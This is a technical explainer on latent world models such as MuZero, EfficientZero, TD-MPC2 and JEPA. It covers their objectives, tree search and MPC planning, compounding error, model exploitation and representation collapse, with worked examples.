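# Latent world models: MuZero, JEPA and the evidence on planning and understanding

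## What latent world models are and how they are used to plan

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. A robot with a good world model can compare the likely results of turning left and turning right before it moves. Some world models predict images or video. In a latent world model, one neural network compresses what the camera records into a short vector of numbers, and another predicts the next vector without generating an image of the future scene. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns its vectors from rewards, values and search results. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn theirs by predicting their own encodings of later observations. Researchers disagree about how much of the world's causal structure these vectors capture, and whether it is enough for planning, understanding and safe control.

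Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it before committing to one. He added that a model need not look like what it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers, but it combined oscillations much as the tide does. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the idea to raw images, using one network to compress video frames, another to forecast the compressed code, and a small controller to pick actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls their paper an explicit homage to a design that Schmidhuber published in 1990. PlaNet and then the Dreamer series developed the approach further. According to Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, DreamerV3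 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

### A robot in two rooms

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from one room to another through a door. A lamp beside the door flickers at random, and a clock on the wall ticks predictably. There is a vase near the shortest route, and breaking it does not reduce the robot's reward. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler version as a test, the Two-Room environment, in which an agent moves between rooms to reach target positions.

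The state $s_t$ is everything about the situation at time $t$ that bears on what happens next, such as the robot's position, the angle of the door and whether the vase is whole. If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The observation $o_t$ is what the sensors deliver, here one camera frame, and it usually shows less than the state (the vase may be behind the robot). The action $a_t$ is a motor command. The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores the outcome of a step, say 10 on delivery and 0 otherwise. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

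$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that delivers the parcel on the sixth step has a value of $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$, while a ten-step detour around the vase has a value of about 3.9. The robot therefore favours the short route, even though the vase is in the way.

The model itself has two parts. An encoder turns an observation into a latent state, and a predictor maps a latent state and an action to the next latent state. (In MuZero's vocabulary these are the representation function and the dynamics function.)

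$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. To look further ahead, a program feeds the predictor its own output, which gives a rollout:

$$\hat z_{t+h}=\mathrm{pred}(\dots\mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t),a_{t+1})\dots,a_{t+h-1})$$

The vectors can be very small. Ha and Schmidhuber compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers and each frame of a shooting game into 64. Compressing a frame this much loses some of its detail.

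### Which of the four to keep

A latent world model used to plan the parcel delivery has to represent the door, since no plan works without it. It can leave out the lamp, because nobody can predict the next flicker and nothing depends on it. It can also leave out the clock, which is easy to predict but irrelevant unless the delivery has a deadline. The vase is a harder case because it doesn't affect the reward but matters a good deal to its owner.

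What a model keeps depends on how it is trained. Training a model to reconstruct its observations encourages it to encode the lamp and the clock in its latent state, because both take up pixels. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a worse effect. A model with limited capacity may use it on the background and neglect small moving objects, because getting the background right lowers the pixel error more reliably. The survey calls this gap between the training target and the needs of control "objective mismatch".

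Training on rewards and values, as in MuZero, creates pressure to encode the door but none to encode the vase. Training a network to predict its own later encodings favours predictable things, such as the clock, over unpredictable ones, such as the lamp. However, the network can also meet this objective by giving every input the same code, a failure called representation collapse that JEPA designers have to prevent. An undisturbed vase is perfectly predictable, so the network can encode it without making its predictions worse, but the objective does not require it to.

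These expectations are based on the form of the objectives, and trained networks may depart from them. But if the encoder leaves the vase out of the latent state, any planner that uses only that state must give the same score to a plan that breaks the vase and an otherwise identical plan that spares it.

### Three uses of a model

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of planning. In decision-time planning, such as tree search and trajectory optimization, the agent consults the model before it acts. In background planning, such as training a policy on imagined data, the agent uses the model to improve itself between interactions with the real environment.

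Tree search suits problems with a modest number of distinct actions. Even there, trying everything is hopeless: four possible actions and ten steps make $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible action sequences and spends more effort on the promising branches. In each simulation it starts from the current state and goes down the tree, choosing at every node the action with the highest score. One common score is

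$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the action so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ counts trials of the action, $P$ is a prior guess at how good the action is, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there, takes an estimated value in place of playing on to the end, and averages the result into the actions that led to it.

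At a node with 100 visits and $c = 1$, driving straight at the doorway averages 0.6 over 60 trials and has a prior of 0.5, so it scores $0.6 + 0.5 \times 10/61 \approx 0.68$. Pushing the door first averages only 0.5, but with 4 trials and a prior of 0.3 it scores $0.5 + 0.3 \times 10/5 = 1.1$, so the search tries it next. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, ran this kind of search with the true rules of chess and Go. MuZero uses a learned predictor instead, and gets $P$ from a network trained on the results of earlier searches.

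Wheel speeds and joint angles vary continuously, which makes a tree of separate branches awkward. Model predictive control (MPC) instead optimizes a short action sequence, executes its first steps, and plans again from the new observation. In LeWorldModel the user supplies a picture of the goal, $o_g$, and the planner looks for the $H$ actions whose rollout ends closest to it in the latent space:

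$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\ \lVert \hat z_H-\mathrm{enc}(o_g)\rVert^2$$

The solver there is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples many action sequences at random, scores each with a rollout, keeps the best, and samples new ones near those, repeating until the plans converge.

When the goal is given as a picture, what the latent state records affects how far each plan appears to end from the goal. If it records the time on a clock and the picture was taken at noon, every plan that ends at three o'clock appears slightly further from the goal. If it records a vase that is whole in the picture, a plan that breaks the vase also appears further from the goal, even though nobody wrote a reward for keeping it whole. A planner that chooses a fixed sequence of actions commits to the later ones without knowing what the robot will have seen by then, so it cannot express a plan such as "try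 the handle, and go round if the door is locked". Replanning after a few steps partly fixes this.

The remaining use is to train a policy that can act without planning. A program starts rollouts from recorded situations. The current policy chooses the actions, the model predicts the next states and rewards, and the program adjusts the policy to favor actions that earned more reward. The finished policy then runs without the model. The Dreamer systems work this way. Dreamer 4's developers trained its model on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, trained the policy to copy the human players, and then improved it using only rollouts generated by the model. (The model also has a decoder that turns latent states back into images.) Running such a policy takes less computation than searching at every step, but a planner can fit its choice to the current situation.

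### How small errors grow

All three uses rest on rollouts, and a rollout hands each error on to the next prediction. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, put a ceiling on the damage. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let $K$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby situations, taking either the model's figure or the environment's, whichever is smaller. Then the error after $n$ steps is at most

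$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1})$$

For a model that misplaces the robot by at most 1 cm per step, the ceiling works out as follows.

| Steps | $K = 0.8$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |

The error levels off below 5 cm if the dynamics pull nearby situations together, but if they push them apart, it is large enough after twenty steps to put the robot in the wrong room. The formula gives a worst-case bound, which is tight for deterministic linear models. It requires $\Delta$ to hold for every state and every action, and a low average error on recorded data does not guarantee this.

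MPC partly remedies compounding error by cutting the rollout short and starting again from a fresh observation, which is why Maes and colleagues say they use it. Another partial remedy is to predict the result of a whole action sequence at once, so that the model never takes its own predictions as input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained such a model in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* and reported better action selection than with a one-step model.

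### Model exploitation

Compounding error would occur even if someone picked the actions blindly. A planner adds a further problem, called model exploitation, because it picks the actions that score best, and an action can score well because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the recordings never show the robot driving into the wall between the rooms, so for a few unusual combinations of wheel speeds the predictor wrongly predicts that it will pass straight through. If one random action sequence in a thousand contains such a combination, a planner that samples a thousand sequences has about a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one. Such a sequence scores very well because the route through the wall is the shortest, and CEM then samples more sequences like it.

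Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen when they trained a controller entirely inside their model of a game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. They then varied the model's temperature, which sets how random its predictions are. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller averaged 2,086 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 a random policy averaged. At 1.15, it averaged 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game, well over the 750 that counts as solving it.

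At low temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to exploit or learn from, and its poor result was not purely due to exploitation. Scores at 1.15 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 points. Adding randomness evidently helped, but finding the right amount took trials in the real game, where the score fell back to 753 at 1.30. A model's fit to its data is therefore a poor guide to its value for planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines model error by its effect on planning. By this definition, a large error does no harm in states that no plan reaches, while even a small error can ruin a plan if it affects a route that the model rates highly.

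### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who praise a world model often conflate three claims: that it predicts well on data like its training data, that it predicts well for actions nobody took, and that its latent state contains the world's real variables.

A model can predict recordings accurately and still be unreliable at predicting the effects of a robot's actions. In the two-room example, suppose that in every recording a caretaker opened the door on the hour and shut it ten minutes later, and the robot never touched it. A model that infers the door's position from the clock will predict new recordings of the same routine perfectly. If the robot then pushes the door at twenty past, that is an intervention, a change made from outside rather than merely observed. The recordings contain no example of it, so the model's past accuracy gives no reason to trust its prediction.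 *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared test platform for such models, makes the general point that accuracy or task success under familiar conditions does not imply that the learned dynamics remain accurate under interventions or support reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. It adds that important events, such as contact between objects, may occur only under behaviour missing from the data.

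The latent state might contain the door's exact angle even if the predictor is wrong about what a push does. Or it might contain only the time of day, and an experimenter could still read "door open" from it correctly on every recording, because in those recordings the door's position always matches the time. A test of whether the state contains the angle has to include cases that break this link, such as a door that is open at half past the hour.

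In this report, "understanding" means measurable versions of the last two claims: how closely the model's predictions for untried actions match what the true environment does, and how accurately one can recover the true variables from the latent state, including in situations where the usual correlations no longer hold.

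## How MuZero learns a model from rewards, values and search

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a simulator of the game's rules, which worked out the position after each move, listed the legal moves and recognised the end of the game. Most problems outside board games have no such simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues; preprint 2019, *Nature* 2020) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a learned model.

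MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for positions deeper in the search tree. Illegal moves never occur in the games it trains on, so the network soon gives them almost no probability. For the same reason, training never corrects the model's predictions of what follows an illegal move, and the search avoids those predictions only because the move's prior probability is so low. The search may also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the final result.

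### Three functions

The model consists of three neural networks. The encoder $h$ and the predictor $g$ work as described earlier, except that the encoder receives several recent observations and the predictor also returns the reward for each step. The remaining network, $f$, computes two things from any latent state: the policy prior $p$, which is a probability for each action, and an estimate of the value. (Schrittwieser and colleagues call $f$ the prediction function, although it doesn't compute the next state.)

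$$\hat z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (\hat r^k,\hat z^k)=g(\hat z^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,\hat v^k)=f(\hat z^k)$$

The superscript counts imagined steps, so $\hat z^3$ is the latent state after three actions that nobody has taken.

These latent states are much larger than the 32 numbers of Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing model. For Atari games, the encoder receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions and produces a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, 9,216 in total. For Go, the grid is as large as the board, so the latent state has 92,416 numbers for 361 points. That is more than enough to represent the whole position, so if such a latent state leaves something out, the training is a more likely cause than a lack of space.

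### One simulation of the search

Each simulation in MuZero's tree search has three stages, called selection, expansion and backup. The original system ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Selection uses a slightly longer version of the score given earlier:

$$Q(z,a)+P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(z)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{N(z)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, and the bracket replaces the constant $c$. The bracket grows as a node collects visits, which slightly strengthens exploration, but $c_2$ is so large that the bracket rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations. Atari rewards can be any size, while a prior is at most 1, so MuZero also rescales $Q$ to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest averages found in the tree so far.

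For example, the parcel robot might be 20 simulations into a search, with three actions to choose from. If the averages in the tree run from 0 to 10, rescaling divides each of them by 10.

| Action | Trials | Average result | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 + 0.25 = 0.87 |
| Left | 7 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81 |
| Right | 3 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73 |

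Suppose the search then follows a second action that is already in the tree and picks a third that leads to a situation not yet there. MuZero expands the tree by running the predictor once to get the reward and the new latent state, running $f$ once to get the prior and the value, and adding a node. Earlier steps need no new computation because the tree stores their results.

In the backup, the search credits each action on the path with the discounted sum of the predicted rewards that followed it, plus the discounted value of the new node. If the three predicted rewards are 0 and the new node has a value of only 1.0, perhaps because the door looks shut, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the result for "forward" is $0.9^3 \times 1.0 \approx 0.73$, which lowers its average from 6.2 to 5.7. In the next simulation "forward" scores 0.809 and "left" scores 0.815, so the search tries "left". Apart from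 the counts, every quantity in this calculation comes from the networks, and the search has no contact with the real environment until the robot moves.

When the simulations end, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into a policy. If forward, left and right have 24, 20 and 6 visits after 50 simulations, their probabilities are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. MuZero can first raise the counts to the power $1/T$, which makes play less random when the temperature $T$ is below 1. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 during training. At 0.25, the same counts give forward a probability of 0.67 and right a probability of 0.003.

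### The training targets

MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. It encodes the observations up to some time $t$, then applies the predictor five times in a row, feeding in the actions that the player really took. At each step it compares the outputs with three targets:

$$L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r^{k})+\ell^{v}(y_{t+k},\hat v^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^{k})\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

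The last term keeps the network weights $\theta$ small. The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the observed reward. Board games have only a final result, so they omit the reward term. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the visit-count policy from the search at that point in the game. The network learns to predict directly the policy that the search took 50 or 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better prediction and can improve it further.

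The value target $y$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari it is an $n$-step return,

$$y_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}$$

where $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the search computed $n$ steps later. With $n = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.997$, a stretch without any points has a target of $0.97\,\nu_{t+10}$, so MuZero is then learning almost entirely from its own later estimate.

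No term in this loss compares a latent state with an observation, or with the encoding of a later observation. The frames at $t+1$ to $t+5$ affect training only indirectly, because the searches that produced the targets started from them. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the latent state has no meaning beyond its use in predicting rewards, values and policies, and need not match the environment's true state. The loss therefore does not push the encoder to record whether the vase is whole. The goal for models of this kind is value equivalence, which means that the model and the true environment give the same value calculations for a stated set of policies.

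Stored games become outdated because a weaker network chose their moves and computed their targets. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network. In the original paper, it took the policy target from this new search in 80 per cent of updates. The rewards and frames stay the same, so the method gets more training out of the same experience. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) also applies the idea to fixed datasets, where the agent cannot play new games.

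### The original results

After training, MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, with somewhat smaller networks, and matched it in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, scored so that random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100 per cent, MuZero reached a median of 2,041 per cent and a mean of 4,999 per cent. The best previous system, R2D2, which learns without a world model, reached 1,921 and 4,025 per cent, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. With 200 million frames, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 731 per cent, compared with 431 per cent for the best earlier system.

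MuZero scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, two games where points are rare and human testers averaged 4,753 and 6,464 respectively. These scores are what one would expect from a model trained only on reward-related targets, but poor exploration alone would explain them, and R2D2 also scored 0 in *Pitfall*.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the length of the search after training. In Go, they gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times what it had in training, and it played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. This is good evidence that the learned model supports long searches in Go, although the test measured strength of play, not the accuracy of individual predictions. In Atari, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations, which they suggest may be because the model is less accurate there. The policy network also played well with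 a single simulation, which amounts to no search.

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari scores without deep search. Its agent acts directly from its policy network and learns a model only as an additional training task. Much of a model's benefit in Atari may therefore come from how learning it shapes the latent state, and lookahead may contribute less than the term "planning" suggests.

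### EfficientZero and the consistency loss

MuZero's three targets per step provide little to learn from when the reward is usually zero and the value is an estimate. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. Their implementation of MuZero reached a mean of 56 per cent of human performance and a median of 23 per cent. EfficientZero, their modified version, reached a mean of 194 per cent and a median of 109 per cent.

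Their most important change was a consistency loss. After predicting the next latent state, EfficientZero encodes the frame that really came next and penalises the difference, for five steps in a row:

$$\ell^{c}=\sum_{k=1}^{5} d\big(\hat z^{k},\ \mathrm{sg}[h(o_{t+k})]\big)$$

The function $d$ measures how far apart the prediction and the encoding of the real frame are after each has passed through a small additional network. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that this term treats the encoding as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. The predictor is now trained to match thousands of numbers at every step, whereas before it was trained only on a reward, a value and a policy.

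A JEPA trains on this same comparison, so EfficientZero is close to being one, but it keeps MuZero's other three terms. Those terms also help to prevent representation collapse, because no network could predict rewards or values from a collapsed latent state. The encoder can still leave out the vase, but if it includes it, training now pushes the predictor to predict correctly whether the vase breaks.

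EfficientZero makes two further changes to deal with errors in the search. It predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately. In *Pong*, for example, it is easy to see that the ball will soon pass the paddle but hard to say on which frame. EfficientZero also corrects old value targets by using fewer of the recorded rewards and running a new search from the point where they stop.

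Ye and colleagues then removed each change in turn. Removing the consistency loss lowered the mean score from 194 to 88 per cent, while removing either of the other two changes lowered it to about 148. These results come from games with image inputs and little data. Ye and colleagues note that de Vries and colleagues had tried a similar loss in two environments with simple, low-dimensional states and found mixed effects.

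Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the frame from the latent state, with the rest of the network frozen. The decoder could reconstruct the current frame with or without the consistency loss, but images decoded from predicted latent states were unrecognisable without it. A decoder can fail because the information is gone, or because the predictor represents it differently from the encoder. Ye and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, a shift in distribution between encoded and predicted states. In either case, plain MuZero's predictor was not producing the latent states that the encoder would have produced a moment later, and its loss did not require it to.

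### Large action spaces, short searches and chance

MuZero's search keeps a count for every action, which becomes impractical when actions are continuous. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in simple robot tasks by dividing each action dimension into five levels. With the same method, a simulated humanoid with 21 joint controls would have $5^{21}$ actions, or nearly 500 trillion. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*. It draws a limited number of actions and searches among those, with a correction to the theory so that improving on the sample still improves the policy. They tested it on Go and two sets of continuous control tasks.

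Searches with few simulations have a different problem. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, and whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who samples from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A player who uses two simulations to try the two most likely actions finds that both are worth 0, picks one of them, and earns nothing. Training on that result would make the policy worse.

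Gumbel MuZero instead adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the priors and tries the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing actions at random from the prior without repeats, so the search sometimes tries unlikely actions. It then eliminates the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, for example, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations. It chooses the final action using the same random numbers and priors, plus the values found in the search. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this action is on average at least as good as following the prior, provided the search evaluates the actions correctly. In MuZero those evaluations come from the learned model, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Gumbel MuZero matched earlier results in Go, chess and Atari and did much better with few simulations,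 in some Go experiments as few as two.

The original predictor is also deterministic, so it gives one next state for each action even when the outcome depends on dice. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors hides a prize of 10, and the player sees the coin before choosing. A sensible player always gets 10. But if the model learned from players who chose at random, it has a single latent state for "after the toss". Each door earns 5 on average from that state, so a search through it values the game at half its true worth. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduces Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. The model first predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the player acts but before the chance event, and then a probability for each of several possible outcomes. The search tree has a chance node for each afterstate, and the search draws an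 outcome from the learned distribution whenever it passes through one (Synced, 2022). The method matched or beat the best earlier results in backgammon and the sliding-tile game 2048, and did no worse than MuZero in Go.

### TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 comes from a separate line of work on robot control, but its model resembles EfficientZero's. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trained an encoder and a predictor, along with networks for reward, value and a policy prior. There is no decoder. Their argument is that accurate prediction of raw observations over long periods is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. The loss for the model, in the notation used above, is

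$$\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^{k}\Big[\lVert \hat z^{k+1}-\mathrm{sg}[h(o_{t+k+1})]\rVert^2+\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r^{k})+\ell^{v}(y_{t+k},\hat v^{k})\Big]$$

where $\lambda$, which is at most 1, can give later steps less weight. The left-hand term is a joint-embedding prediction, and the other two are MuZero's reward and value terms. The search-policy term is missing. TD-MPC2 trains its policy prior to choose actions with a high estimated value, with a bonus for keeping some randomness, and does so without changing the encoder.

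The system chooses actions using MPC with a sampling planner much like CEM, except that some of the sampled action sequences come from the policy prior. The planner scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the estimated value of the state where it ends, so a short plan can account for later rewards. It then takes a weighted average that favours the higher-scoring sequences, whereas CEM keeps only the best ones. After a fixed number of rounds, the system executes one action.

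Such a planner would favor actions whose values are overestimated, so TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and builds its targets from the lower estimate of two networks picked at random. It also splits the latent vector into groups and forces the numbers in each group to be positive and add up to 1, which Hansen and colleagues found essential for stable training.

The TD-MPC2 paper compares the system with DreamerV3, the original TD-MPC and SAC, a standard method that uses no model, on 104 simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 did best overall with a single set of hyperparameters. The paper also reports training one model with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks. Only ten tasks supplied images, so most of this evidence is about control from direct measurements such as joint angles, where the encoder has less to filter out.

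### Video compression

MuZero has had at least one use outside research, in compressing YouTube videos with the VP9 format. For each frame, the encoder must choose a number from 0 to 255 that sets how much quality to give up. Bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a fast-moving ending, so the choice requires planning. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to choose these numbers, with 200 simulations per frame.

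The agent aims for the best picture within a size limit, and the limit is much harder to meet for some videos than for others. Mandhane and colleagues therefore scored each attempt against the agent's running average on the same video and limit. The score was generally +1 for doing better and −1 for doing worse, with the size limit taking priority over quality. They also trained the model to predict other measurements of the encoded video, so its latent state had to support predictions that the original three targets would not have required.

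On 3,062 five-second clips, the videos were 6.28 per cent smaller on average than with the standard controller at equal quality. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports a 4 per cent reduction after launch on part of YouTube's live traffic. That figure is the company's own and covers a wider range of videos than the test did. Zhernov described the work to Fortune (2022) as "one tiny step into the real world". Video encoding is also a low-risk use for a learned model, since a bad plan makes a video larger or less sharp but endangers nobody.

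### Work in 2025 and 2026

MuZero has become standard material. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as one of the main families of methods, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it as the classic example of a latent world model built for planning. Newer research tends to keep most of the design and change one part. For example, *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) takes TD-MPC2 as its baseline and, like it, has no decoder.

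COMET, the system in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), divides the latent state into slots, each meant to hold one object, and searches over predicted sets of slots. Standard MuZero puts everything into one vector or grid. In the two-room example, the door and the vase might each have a slot, which would make it easier to represent an action that affects only one of them.

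According to *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), MuZero's complexity has so far hindered formal study of it. The paper analyses a much simpler related method, which learns latent states by predicting costs in systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

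## How joint-embedding predictive architectures learn and plan

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can learn from recordings alone, whereas MuZero needs someone to define a reward before it can learn. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) made JEPA the centrepiece of a design for machines that learn about the world mainly by observation. The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and LeCun claims no priority for its ideas, almost all of which he credits to earlier authors.

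### LeCun's proposal

The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from a series of actions. A cost module scores how bad each state is. Part of the cost is hard-wired, and the rest comes from a critic that learns to predict future costs. These two parts roughly correspond to reward and value with the sign reversed. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

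The agent can act in two modes. In Mode-1, a policy maps the state straight to an action. In Mode-2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, the cost module adds up their costs, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the total. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how the total cost would change with each action and adjust all the actions at once. This method is model predictive control with a learned model and a learned cost. The policy can then learn to imitate the resulting plans, much as MuZero's policy prior learns from its searches. LeCun (2026) still presents this design in his slides, which list guardrail objectives for safety separately from the task objective.

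LeCun calls the cost "energy", and he uses the same word for a measure of mismatch between two observations. Let $x$ be a video up to now and $y$ a possible continuation. An energy function gives a low number if $y$ is compatible with $x$ and a higher number if it is not. In a JEPA the energy is the prediction error between encodings:

$$E(x,y)=\min_u\ D\big(\mathrm{enc}(y),\ \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(x),u)\big)$$

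Here $D$ is a distance and $u$ represents whatever $x$ does not determine. If $x$ shows a car approaching a fork in the road, $u$ might be "left" or "right". Both continuations then have low energy because each matches the prediction for some value of $u$. The encoder can also discard unpredictable details. If it gives the same code to two continuations that differ only in how the leaves moved, the predictor doesn't have to forecast the leaves.

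Most later JEPA world models leave out $u$. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution, describes the existing models as deterministic. A deterministic model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If the door in the two-room example is locked half the time and nothing in view shows whether it is locked, the predicted latent state after a push lies midway between the codes for "open" and "shut". That state may not correspond to any real situation.

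### How the encoder collapses

Suppose a robot moves along a line, and each action $a$ moves it by $a$ metres, plus or minus a random slip of 10 cm. The encoder has a single weight $w$ and turns a position $x$ into $z = wx$. The best predictor adds $wa$ to the current $z$. Its error is $w$ times the slip, so the squared error is $0.01w^2$.

| Weight $w$ | Codes for 0, 1 and 2 metres | Squared prediction error |
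|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Shrinking $w$ always lowers the error, so training shrinks it until the code is constant. This minimizes the loss but makes the model useless. Every plan ends at distance zero from every goal, so a planner has no basis for choosing among them.

Collapse can also be partial. If an encoder records only the clock on the wall, its codes vary from frame to frame and are perfectly predictable, but they contain nothing about the robot. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the codes vary but occupy only a few of the available dimensions.

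An older way to prevent collapse is to also train on mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video and the end of another, and raise their energy. LeCun argues against these contrastive methods because the number of mismatched pairs they need may grow exponentially with the dimension of the latent state. He prefers to require directly that both encodings be as informative as possible about their inputs, that the second be easy to predict from the first, and that $u$ carry as little information as possible. If $u$ were as large as the encoding of $y$, the predictor could copy $u$ and the error would always be zero. He uses a method called VICReg to express "informative" as a formula. Later JEPA systems also use other ways of preventing collapse.

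### A slowly moving target

I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, use two copies of the encoder. V-JEPA 2, the successor that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe, trains in the same way. A program cuts a video into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them. One encoder processes the visible blocks, and the predictor uses the result to estimate the encodings of the hidden ones. The other encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the correct answers:

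$$\ell=\big\lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}_{\theta}(x),m)-\mathrm{sg}[\mathrm{enc}_{\bar\theta}(y)]\big\rVert_1,\qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow\mu\bar\theta+(1-\mu)\theta$$

Here $m$ marks the positions of the hidden blocks, and the double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences. Because of the stop-gradient, training never adjusts the target encoder to reduce the loss. Its weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's weights. If $\mu$ is 0.999, for example, the average from a thousand updates ago still makes up about 37 per cent of the current one.

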